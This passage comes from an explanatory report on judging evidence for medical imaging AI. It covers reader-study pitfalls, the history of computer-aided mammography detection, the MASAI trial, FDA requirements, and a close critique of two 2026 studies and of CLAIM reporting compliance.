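| Readers' specialty and yearly volume | Specialists will gain as much as the study's generalists | What did each reader score with and without AI? |
| Threshold for a positive reading | The software helps readers see more disease, when it only made them less cautious | Did false alarms rise along with sensitivity? |
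| Correct answers that readers changed to wrong ones | The software does no harm when it errs | How many answers changed in each direction? |
| Size and stage of the extra cancers | Finding more cancers saves lives | How advanced were the cancers that only aided readers found? |

The mix of cases more than doubled the gain in the example of easy and hard cancers. In the knee X-ray study, the students no longer improved significantly when the investigators scored them against the expert panel.

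### What a positive reading means when disease is rare

Disease frequency has the largest effect on how impressive a result sounds. The table applies the pooled sensitivity and specificity from Zhao and colleagues (0.67 and 0.82 unaided, 0.79 and 0.87 with AI) to two groups of 10,000 people. Half the people in one group have cancer, as in a typical reader study, compared with 0.6% in the other.

| | 50% have cancer | 0.6% have cancer |
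|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Cancers found, unaided → aided | 3,350 → 3,950 | 40 → 47 |
| False alarms, unaided → aided | 900 → 650 | 1,789 → 1,292 |
| Positive readings that are right, unaided → aided | 79% → 86% | 2.2% → 3.5% |

A paper could truthfully report that 86% of positive readings with AI were correct. If it left out that half the cases in the study were cancers, a doctor might tell a patient with a positive result that she almost certainly had cancer. In a group where cancer is much rarer, about 96 of every 100 people with a positive reading might not have cancer.

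AI still helps when the disease is rare. In the second group, clinicians using it would find 7 more cancers and raise about 500 fewer false alarms. But the same result can sound very different depending on how it is reported. A paper could describe the rise in predictive value from 2.2% to 3.5% as a 60% improvement or as a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast for screening. None of the pooled studies used mammograms, and clinicians who screen healthy people behave differently from readers in a laboratory. Readers in the pooled studies wrongly called 13% to 18% of disease-free cases positive, while radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial recalled only about 2% of all women screened. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that in the trial's interim analysis, 28.3% of recalls with AI and 24.8% without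 it turned out to be cancer. The figure with AI is roughly eight times the 3.5% in the table.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

An earlier generation of breast screening software went from promising studies to wide use to disappointment. These computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and the FDA approved the first one in 1998, long before today's deep learning programs.

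*Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000) reports on 427 earlier mammograms from women in whom radiologists found cancer at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms had warranted a recall. The CAD software marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, so the paper concluded that CAD could potentially have prevented 77% of the radiologists' misses.

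Freer and Ulissey (2001), in *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*, tested computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine practice at one community breast centre. Radiologists read each of 12,860 screening mammograms without CAD, then immediately again with its marks. With CAD, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%, from 41 to 49, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had raised its payments for CAD by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

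*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined the use of CAD in practice, with registry data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The number of cancers found changed little, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, and the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% was not statistically significant.

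*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) was a larger study and covered digital mammograms, which had by then replaced film. It compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD were less sensitive when they used it.

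Neither registry study was randomised, so facilities that bought CAD may have differed from those that did not. Even so, a 19.5% gain should have been visible in datasets this large.

The early papers did not hide their methods. Warren Burhenne and colleagues disclosed how they chose the cases and that they were estimating a potential benefit. They reached their 77% estimate by assuming that a radiologist would act on every correct mark, although CAD also marked many harmless spots and radiologists got used to dismissing them. Freer and Ulissey disclosed the rise in recalls and the reading order, which can lower the unaided score, as in any sequential study. They also reported how many cancers the radiologists found, but not how many were missed altogether. A reader who worked through these details in 2001 could have seen that the gain was uncertain and rested on eight cancers.

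The failure of CAD is weak evidence about today's programs, which use different methods, but it is stronger evidence that a favourable early study can mislead, even when its paper is fairly open about its details.

### What MASAI measured

Breast screening now has the randomised evidence that computer-aided detection lacked when hospitals bought it. The MASAI trial investigators have published their results in stages, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, separates them because they concern different groups and outcomes. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2 that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

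Ciurescu and colleagues report that, with all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm.

Gommers and colleagues published the MASAI trial's latest results, on interval cancers, in January 2026. A reader study cannot measure interval cancers because its cases already have known diagnoses and its readings don't change anyone's care. MASAI, which found a gain in sensitivity, followed each woman for two years after a real decision about whether to call her back.

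| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Published sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer were diagnosed between screening rounds, so most of the other 1.2 must be cancers that had not yet been diagnosed in the group without AI. All of these extra detections count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Some of the cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

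The trial's published figures don't show whether the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous ones caught early or slow ones that would have stayed harmless. The next screening round could help, because if AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find more cancers in the group screened without it. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which could be true of either kind.

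MASAI did not measure deaths. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". A surrogate stands in for the outcome patients care about. Lång's view is reasonable, but the trial showed only that AI-supported screening was no worse on that surrogate.

Studies in other countries also found higher cancer detection with AI. In Denmark's national programme, the review of over-detection reports, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after the programme added AI to double reading, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. These comparisons were not randomised, and the German radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the cases they used it on may have differed from the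 rest. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, Ciurescu and colleagues report a 13.8% higher detection rate with AI.

England has started a larger trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening, a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Conclusions stronger than the data

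*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. Sixty-one of the abstracts stated that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians. But only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, only six took place in a real clinical setting, and the median number of clinicians in the comparison was four. Only 31 of the papers stated that further prospective studies or trials were needed.

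Claims about the software alone have similar problems. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones. More than 80% claimed that the new method was better. The researchers used the published results to estimate the probability that the ranking had arisen by chance, which exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classifying images and 53% of papers on outlining structures. Most of those papers compared averages without allowing for chance, the same omission that makes a reader study's mean gain hard to interpret.

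Reviews of reader studies can also claim more than their data support. Zhao and colleagues conclude cautiously that AI "may benefit" clinicians, but they describe their focus on MRMC studies as a way to assess AI "in a clinical environment". Readers in these studies interpret a fixed set of images chosen by investigators. Zhao and colleagues judged that 17 of the 34 studies raised concerns about bias, mainly because of the order of the readings, and that the concerns were serious in four.

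The overall average can also mislead a buyer. Sensitivity rose by 12 points across all the pooled studies, but by 7 points in the seven studies of lung cancer on chest X-rays (0.55 to 0.62) and by 16 points in the five MRI studies (0.71 to 0.87). A hospital that used the average to decide whether to buy chest X-ray software would expect about 1.7 times the gain found in the chest X-ray studies.

Press releases are often less careful than papers. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers in MASAI, 82 compared with 93, without giving a confidence interval. The trial's interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The announcement also lists 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 19% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes. Gommers and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, and rough intervals calculated from their counts include no difference for all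 three. Their counts of large cancers, 38 and 48, give a reduction of 21%, not 19%.

Ciurescu and colleagues set a better example in reporting their pooled analysis of MASAI and two other prospective studies. They published the detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55) for completeness but advised against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

### Who paid for the study

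Vendors have an interest in favourable results, and they often take part in the research. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) checked 237 papers on 100 commercial radiology products, in a review that Antonissen and colleagues later updated. The vendor had neither contributed money nor supplied an author for 49% of the papers, and had some involvement in the rest.

That count does not show whether vendors changed the results. The best evidence that they might comes from other areas of medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drugs and devices and found that industry-sponsored research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Most of that evidence concerns drugs, so the figure may not apply to imaging software.

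A reviewer should know who paid for a study, who chose the cases, who analysed the answers and who could stop publication. A vendor's involvement is not a reason to dismiss the study, because companies have to test their products and nobody else may be willing to pay. The funders listed for MASAI are a cancer charity, a body representing Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government, with no company among them.

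### The case for reader studies

Despite these problems, reader studies are often the right design, partly because they are fast. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then, a newer version of Transpara had already done better on stored mammograms in Larsen and colleagues' test. Investigators could compare two versions in a reader study within months, and no patient would be at risk if one turned out to be poor.

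The FDA also notes that a test in real clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare, because it could need too many patients. Nakagawa and colleagues had only 168 cases for their whole study of nose and sinus tumours, including those they used to train the software, so a trial that randomised tens of thousands of such patients would not be feasible.

Regulators accept enriched case sets for these reasons, provided that companies describe them. Companies also need to design the sets to avoid bias and reflect the intended patients, according to the Digital Medicine Society's (DiMe) summary of the FDA guidance.

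A good reader study can also get the direction of an effect right. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study of an early version of Transpara. With the software, radiologists' sensitivity rose 3 percentage points to 86% and their specificity rose 2 points to 79%. Their AUC rose by 0.02, and reading time per case barely changed. Years later, in the MASAI trial, sensitivity was also higher with a version of the same product. However, the gain was a different size, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, far higher than in the reader study. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. A hospital could have used the reader study to decide that the software deserved a trial, but not to predict its recall rate.

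The same recommendations include a warning about comparing AI with radiologists. In reader studies of mammograms, the AI alone had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and the human readers 0.81. When researchers instead compared the AI with radiologists' original decisions in consecutive screening, the two performed about equally. Radiologists may do worse in a laboratory, where they often lack a woman's earlier mammograms. The comparison with original decisions can also favour the radiologists if follow-up was too short to confirm cancers that only the AI marked. No one can tell which explanation applies unless the paper describes both the reading conditions and the follow-up.

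### What the FDA required in 2026

On 22 October 2025, the FDA received a petition from Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, to exempt some software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification under certain conditions. Premarket notification, also called a 510(k), is the application in which a company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA did not relax its requirements for detection software in 2026.

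*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that the FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026. The agency reviewed every application it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put all of them on hold at some stage, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice if the software got worse. Radiologists often cannot tell whether a mark on a mammogram is right without a biopsy.

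Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it had never meant to reduce safeguards. It argued that American patients are losing out because other countries make more of these tools available. The FDA received more than 45 comments, and Carey reports that most opposed the petition.

In January 2020, the FDA moved several kinds of detection software into a lower risk class. Companies must still show that the software improves readers' performance, but the regulation does not require a particular kind of study. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported at the time that it allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, as applicable. The American College of Radiology notes that the FDA commonly recommends multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies for this purpose, but that the regulation does not explicitly require them.

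The same regulation can help a reviewer find details missing from a journal paper. The product's labelling must describe the intended patients, the intended users and their training, and how they should read the images. It must also summarise the test methods and the dataset, with results broken down by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment. A hospital considering a purchase can ask the company for the labelling and compare it with the published study.

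Two other FDA actions in 2026 did not change these duties. On 6 January, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, but ACR reports that the agency still oversees software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis. In August, an FDA discussion paper suggested a different kind of evidence for generative AI devices, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A company would test its device on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in a clinical evaluation before selling it. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

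## Checking two published papers against the requirements

This section checks two reader studies from 2026 against sixteen questions based on the requirements for cases, reference standard, readers, sessions and analysis. One study tested AI in breast screening on tens of thousands of women, and the other tested language models on written MRI reports from 200 patients.

### AI as the second reader in breast screening

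In the UK, two people read each screening mammogram. If they disagree, or at some centres if either wants to recall the woman, the decision goes to a further review called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the effect of replacing the second person with AI.

The investigators ran a Google program on the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres. They excluded 4,354 women whose mammograms the program could not process, for example because of implants, and 44 more because of poor clinical records. For the other 45,602, they compared two ways of reaching a decision, one using the original first and second readers and the other using the original first reader and the AI. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate under each centre's own rules, 3,449 times without AI and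 5,283 times with it.

A woman counted as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. That includes cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round, so sensitivity looks low. Sensitivity was 48.0% without AI and 49.2% with it, a difference of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.5% without AI and 96.8% with it. The study tested whether AI was no worse, allowing a loss of up to 5 points on each measure, and AI passed on both.

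The table shows how many women with cancer each method flagged before and after arbitration. The counts come from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was diagnosed | Women | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Later, within 39 months | 371 | 51 → 21 | 124 → 31 |
| All | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

With AI, the first two readings flagged more than twice as many of the later cancers, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had flagged. They had good reason in some cases, because in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the investigators knew, the AI had not marked the right place. The pairs also correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms.

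### Language models and plaque in the neck arteries

Plaque in the carotid arteries of the neck can cause strokes. Radiologists can sort it into six American Heart Association (AHA) classes, with class VI for plaques that have bled or have a damaged surface. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help readers classify plaque. The readers chose a class for each of the patient's two carotid arteries from the written MRI report, without seeing any images.

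Two junior radiologists (4 to 5 years' experience) and two senior ones (7 to 9 years) classified the same 400 arteries three times, first without AI, then with the small model Qwen3-8B and with DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger. The prompts for both models included the AHA criteria. An expert panel had set the reference standard, also working from the reports.

| | No AI | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
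|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, juniors | 61.75% | 83.12% | 87.75% |
| Agreement with the panel, seniors | 77.00% | 87.50% | 92.25% |
| Class VI arteries found, juniors | 60.9% | 83.8% | 88.7% |
| Class VI arteries found, seniors | 70.7% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| Seconds per case | 35.6 | 31.9 | 60.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 alone agreed with the panel on 87.41% of the full set of 866 arteries. The juniors did about as well with its help.

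### Sixteen questions

"Stated" means a reader can answer the question from the article, whether or not the answer is reassuring. Both articles have supplements, and the one for the breast screening study includes its protocol, so a reviewer should check the supplements before sending a question. The third column gives the matching item in the STARD-AI guideline by Sounderajah and colleagues, which a reviewer can cite to an editor.

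| Subject | Question | STARD-AI | Breast screening | Neck arteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1. Where did the cases come from, and how did the investigators choose them? | 9, 10 | Stated (Methods, case selection) | Partly (Methods, study design) |
| | 2. How many did they remove or replace, and why? | 24 | Partly (Methods, case selection) | Stated (Methods, study design) |
| | 3. How many had each diagnosis? | 26a, 28 | Stated (Results, study population) | Stated (Results, baseline characteristics) |
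| | 4. Could any case have helped to train or adjust the AI? | 15b | Stated (Methods, case selection) | Stated (Methods, study design) |
| Reference standard | 5. What decided the correct answer? | 16a | Stated (Methods, positive and negative definitions) | Stated (Methods, reference standard) |
| | 6. Who set it, and were they independent of the AI? | 12, 17b | Partly (Methods, localization) | Partly (Methods, reference standard) |
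| Readers | 7. What were their specialty, experience, yearly volume and earlier AI use? | None | Stated (Methods, readers) | Partly (Methods, reader study) |
| | 8. How did the investigators train them? | None | Stated (Methods, reader training) | Not stated |
| | 9. How did each reader perform? | None | Not stated | Stated (Results, reader study) |
| Sessions | 10. In what order did they work with and without AI? | None | Partly (Methods, reading conditions) | Stated (Methods, reader study) |
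| | 11. How long was the gap before they saw a case again? | None | Not stated | Partly (Methods, reader study) |
| | 12. What information did they have each time? | 17a | Stated (Methods, reading conditions) | Partly (Methods, reader study) |
| Analysis | 13. How did the investigators decide on the number of cases? | 22 | Stated (Methods, sample size) | Stated (Methods, statistical analysis) |
| | 14. What was the main outcome, and did they fix it in advance? | 36, 37 | Stated (Methods, primary analysis) | Stated (Methods, reader study) |
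| | 15. What is the confidence interval for the gain, and does it cover other readers? | 31 | Partly (Methods, primary analysis) | Not stated |
| | 16. How many right answers became wrong with AI? | None | Partly (Methods, post-hoc analysis) | Partly (Results, reader study) |

The breast screening paper fully answers nine questions, partly answers five and leaves two unanswered. The neck artery paper fully answers eight, partly answers six and leaves two unanswered. Like CLAIM, the list is not a scoring system, and these totals are close even though the breast screening study is much stronger.

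The breast screening paper describes its readers in unusual detail. The 18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers had 3 to 36 years' experience and read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year. Only one had used AI before. They trained with a ten-minute vendor video and 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the true answer, then practised on 28 more. Wang and colleagues used CLAIM, which has no item on readers, and do not report their readers' training, yearly volume or earlier use of AI.

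### Gaps in the breast screening paper

The most important gap concerns women whose cases went to arbitration twice. Both methods used the same first reader, and one centre arbitrated every recall, so any woman the first reader recalled there needed arbitration both with and without AI. Warren and colleagues mixed the two kinds of case in batches of ten, but do not report how long passed between the two readings or whether the same person could take part in both.

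If readers remembered a woman's case, they would tend to make the same decision again, which would make the two methods look more alike. The main conclusion would probably still hold, because with an interval of the same width, the pairs using AI would have had to miss about 30 more cancers before AI failed the test. The result on earlier detection is less robust. A pair that had dismissed a woman without AI might dismiss her again despite the AI's marks, so the count of 31 later cancers could be too low. A reviewer should ask how many women's cases were arbitrated both with and without AI, whether the same reader could see a woman's case twice, and what the shortest gap between the two readings was.

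The confidence interval is also weak because the analysis groups arbitrations by pair. The pairs were not fixed, so one reader could belong to several groups that the analysis treats as separate. A better method might widen the interval, but it would have to be more than three times as wide to reach the 5-point limit. The questions to ask are what the interval is after allowing for each reader's share in several pairs, and whether the result is meant to apply to other readers.

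The other gaps are smaller. The investigators replaced women under 68 who had a normal mammogram but no later screening, and added interval cancers from other years because the local records were incomplete. The article doesn't report how many women they replaced or how many cancers they added.

| Gap | How a plausible answer would change the conclusion | Question to send |
|---|---|---|
| Women replaced | A few hundred would change little, but several thousand would mean that the result mainly applies to women who attend regularly | How many women did you replace, and how many interval cancers did you add? |
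| People who marked where the cancers were | If they saw the AI's boxes, they may have drawn theirs nearby, and the AI was in the wrong place more often than reported | How many people marked the cancers, how experienced were they, and what could they see? |
| Results for each reader | If a few readers did most of the overruling, more training for them might save some of the 93 cancers | How often did each reader's pairs overrule the AI, and how often were they right? |
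| Right decisions that became wrong with AI | If readers found 30 cancers only with AI and 21 only without it, the net gain of 9 would hide those 21 losses | Could you move these counts from the supplement into the article? |

### Checking the breast screening paper against other accounts

Comparing a paper with other accounts of the same research can raise more questions for reviewers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same program alone at five centres, including these two. They count 191 cancers found at screening at one of the two, where Warren and colleagues count 183. Even if all eight additional cancers had been caught without AI and missed with it, sensitivity would still be 0.1 points higher with AI.

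The reported time saving has a bigger discrepancy. Warren and colleagues report that AI cut reading time by 40% overall, with 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. They assume that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but they calculate the percentage by dividing the time saved by the time spent on ordinary readings, leaving arbitration out of the total.

| In units of one ordinary reading | Without AI | With AI |
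|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations, at five units each | 17,245 | 26,415 |
| Total | 108,449 | 72,017 |

On these totals the saving is 34%. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption about arbitration and included it in the total, but also counted the women whose images the AI could not process, and got 32% across five centres. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's public announcement, presents the 36–44% figure as the reduction in readers' overall time.

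The five-to-one ratio of arbitration time to ordinary reading time comes from a 2005 study of older software. If the ratio is ten to one, the saving falls to 22%. The article does not report how long arbitration took in its own study, although the readers arbitrated thousands of cases. A reviewer should ask how long arbitration took with and without AI, and what share of all reading time was saved.

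The study's public registry entry also differs from the article. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022) defines a cancer-free woman as one with a second normal mammogram at least 31 months later, but the article accepts 24 months. The entry covers women screened from 2016 onwards, but the article includes mammograms from as early as 2011. The entry also omits the 5-point limit, although Kelly and colleagues state that the trial's managers agreed on it before the study began. The shorter follow-up could label a few women with undiagnosed cancer as healthy, but this would probably change the comparison little because both methods would be tested on the same women. It still matters when the investigators changed these rules and whether they had seen any results by then.

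### Gaps in the neck artery paper

Wang and colleagues do not state whether the radiologists had the written AHA criteria when they worked without AI. The criteria greatly improved the models' agreement with the panel. Qwen3-8B alone agreed on 38.91% of arteries with a simple prompt and on 81.52% when the prompt contained the criteria. If the radiologists worked from memory at first, a printed copy of the criteria might have produced much of their gain with AI. If it had raised the juniors from 62% to 75%, for example, DeepSeek-R1 would have added 13 points instead of 26, and a hospital could get half the benefit without any software. The question to send Wang and colleagues is whether readers had the written criteria in the unaided session and, if not, how well they do with the criteria alone.

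The two sessions with AI were six weeks apart, but the article doesn't report the gap between the unaided session and the first aided one. If it was only a few days, readers may have remembered the reports. Wang and colleagues found that scores in the two aided sessions differed by less than one point, which suggests little practice effect by then, but this comparison doesn't measure how much readers learned from their first attempt. If practice and memory accounted for 5 points of the juniors' gain with DeepSeek-R1, the remaining 21 points would still be a large gain. A reviewer should ask for the shortest gap any reader had between the unaided session and the first aided one.

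The article reports p-values for the readers' gains but no confidence intervals. The four readers' scores, worked out from the published averages and spreads, were 60.75%, 62.75%, 75.25% and 78.75% without AI and 87.25%, 88.25%, 90.75% and 93.75% with DeepSeek-R1. The average gain was 20.6 points, and a rough confidence interval that treats the four as a sample of radiologists runs from about 10 to 31 points. That supports a real benefit but leaves its size uncertain. The article should report an interval that accounts for variation among both readers and patients.

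The juniors' published kappa without AI, 0.041, is hard to believe. It is barely above chance, although they matched the panel on 61.75% of arteries, which would give an ordinary kappa of about 0.5. The paper uses a weighted kappa, which penalises errors more heavily when the classes are further apart, so most of the errors would have to be between distant classes. But the most common error was calling class VI plaques IV–V, the next class down. The abstract reports a rise in kappa from 0.231 to 0.775 for all four readers, so a reviewer should ask for a table of each reader's answers against the panel's.

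| Gap | How a plausible answer would change the conclusion | Question to send |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the 200 patients | Their mean age was 55, against 66 in the full group of 433, so they may not represent the hospitals' patients | How did you draw the sample, and why are these patients so much younger? |
| Authors of the prompt | If panel members wrote it, the models may share the panel's habits, and agreement would overstate accuracy | Did anyone on the panel help to write the prompt? |
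| Readers' training, yearly volume and earlier AI use | If they rarely classify plaque, specialists would gain less | How many of these scans does each reader report in a year, and what practice did they have? |
| Seniors' new errors | Juniors went from a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of 800 readings, and a similar number among seniors would cancel more of their smaller gain | How many of the seniors' right answers became wrong, and with which model? |

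### A weak design can be fully disclosed

The neck artery study's main design weaknesses are all in cells marked "stated". Wang and colleagues disclose that the unaided session always came first, the panel worked from text, and they did not calculate a sample size beforehand. They list all three as limitations, which is good reporting but does not remove the problems.

The text-based reference standard matters most. If the original radiologist overlooked bleeding in a plaque, the report will not mention it, and the panel, the model and the readers can all agree on the wrong class. The study therefore measures how consistently people sort descriptions, not how accurately they diagnose plaque. Wang and colleagues mostly keep to that claim, but in one figure caption they describe a case as "AI preventing clinical overdiagnosis", which nobody could know without looking at the scan.

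The missing sample size calculation is a less serious omission, because a gain of about 20 points is easy to detect with 400 arteries. It matters more for the finding that junior readers gain most, which is based on two readers in each group.

Warren and colleagues also disclose a weak choice, which was to allow specificity to fall by as much as 5 percentage points. Without AI, 3.5% of women without cancer were recalled. A 5-point loss would have raised that to 8.5%, so AI could have more than doubled the false alarms and still passed. They acknowledge that they could have set a smaller limit. The choice did no harm here because specificity did not fall.

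A risk-of-bias tool would identify problems that the "stated" marks don't show. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes one such tool, QUADAS-C, which covers how a study allocates the two tests and whether people interpret one without knowing the result of the other. In the neck artery study, the radiologists had classified every report themselves before they saw a model's answer.

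Wang and colleagues fixed the order to keep the AI from influencing the unaided answers. Without adding any readings, they could have had two of the four radiologists start with AI, waited six weeks before the unaided session, and given everyone the written criteria throughout.

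## How often papers comply and what improves compliance

Papers omit many details that reporting checklists cover, as well as details that no checklist covers. The largest count comes from *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025), which gathered published reviews that had used the 42-item 2020 version of CLAIM to assess imaging studies. Fifteen of the reviews gave results for each item, covering 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024.

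The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and the middle half of the studies reported between 59% and 75%. About one study in ten reported fewer than half. Eleven items were missing from at least half of the studies they applied to.

| Subject | Items missing from at least half of studies |
|---|---|
| Data | De-identification, handling of missing data, sample size, flow of cases through the study, patients' characteristics |
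| Results | Statistical uncertainty, accuracy with its precision, analysis of wrong answers, methods for explaining the AI's output |
| Openness | Registration, access to the full protocol |

None of the eleven items concerns the reference standard or the annotators, but an item stays off the list if just over half of studies report it. The result is therefore compatible with Mai and colleagues being unable to identify a reference standard in 41% of the MRI studies they examined. Over the whole period, studies also became less likely to report why they chose their reference standard, which annotation tools they used and how much the annotators disagreed. These trends were fairly weak, and all three were weaker in the years after 2020 alone.

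Compliance was higher in studies published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 than in earlier ones (p = 0.004), but it did not keep rising afterwards. This comparison cannot show that the checklist caused the improvement. The raw number of items reported did not differ significantly between the two periods (p = 0.15). Two items that matter for reader studies, the sample size and the flow of cases, were reported more often after 2020.

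*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a smaller 2026 review of software that looks for bone loss around dental implants, reports a similar result, with a mean compliance of 73.3%. None of the studies it covered reported a registration or made a protocol available.

### Claims that authors make for themselves

Koçak and colleagues relied on outside assessors. An earlier review by Koçak and two other researchers found that authors' own statements about CLAIM are less dependable. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises that review and reports that only 12 of the 118 eligible papers that cited CLAIM (10%) supplied a completed checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned some kind of adherence without supplying one.

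The investigators also checked the claims item by item. On average 81% were valid, with a range of 57% to 93%. At the average rate, a paper that ticks 35 items would have about seven that the text does not support. A completed form still helps peer reviewers by giving the page where each detail should appear, but they have to check that it is there.

### Reader studies scored with CLAIM

Zhao and colleagues applied CLAIM to their 34 reader studies of cancer. The lowest average scores were 0.31 for the items on training the model, 0.55 for those on the reference standard and 0.66 for those on dividing the data into training and test sets.

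These scores are less alarming than they look, partly because 23 of the 34 studies used commercial or existing software, sometimes adapted, so many of the items on model training had little relevance to the investigators' work. Zhao and colleagues also point out that CLAIM's reference standard items mainly concern the labels used to build a model, which can differ from the answers used to score readers. On QUADAS-C, the risk-of-bias tool, they rated most of the same studies as low risk for the reference standard, because in most of them neither the readers nor the AI helped set it. Their main concern about bias was the order of the readings, which does not affect a CLAIM score.

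### Why adherence scores are hard to compare

Tejani and colleagues did not design CLAIM as a score, and one problem with treating it as one is that some items do not apply to every study. A study that reports 26 of the 42 items scores 62%, but if four items do not apply to it, its compliance is 26 out of 38, or 68%. Koçak and colleagues recommend that all reviews allow for this, but only 18 of the 33 they examined for overall scores had done so. A commentary on their work, *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), gives the example of a study of a commercial device in a clinic, which can hardly be expected to report the starting values of the model's parameters.

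A compliance score gives every item the same weight. A paper that omits its method for removing patients' names loses as many points as one that omits its confidence intervals, although only the missing confidence intervals make the result harder to trust.

Assessors also disagree when they score papers. More than one person assessed the papers in 28 of the 33 reviews, but only three of these reviews tested how well the assessors agreed. Two found good agreement on total scores, although in one of them agreement varied from item to item. *AID-RT*, a paper on documenting AI for radiotherapy, describes a test in which six researchers independently scored ten radiotherapy papers with two other instruments, TRIPOD and PROBAST, and agreed no better than chance.

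*Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* recommends adding a scoring system to CLAIM to measure risk of bias. That would add to the confusion between reporting guidelines and risk-of-bias tools.

### What the FDA's public summaries disclose

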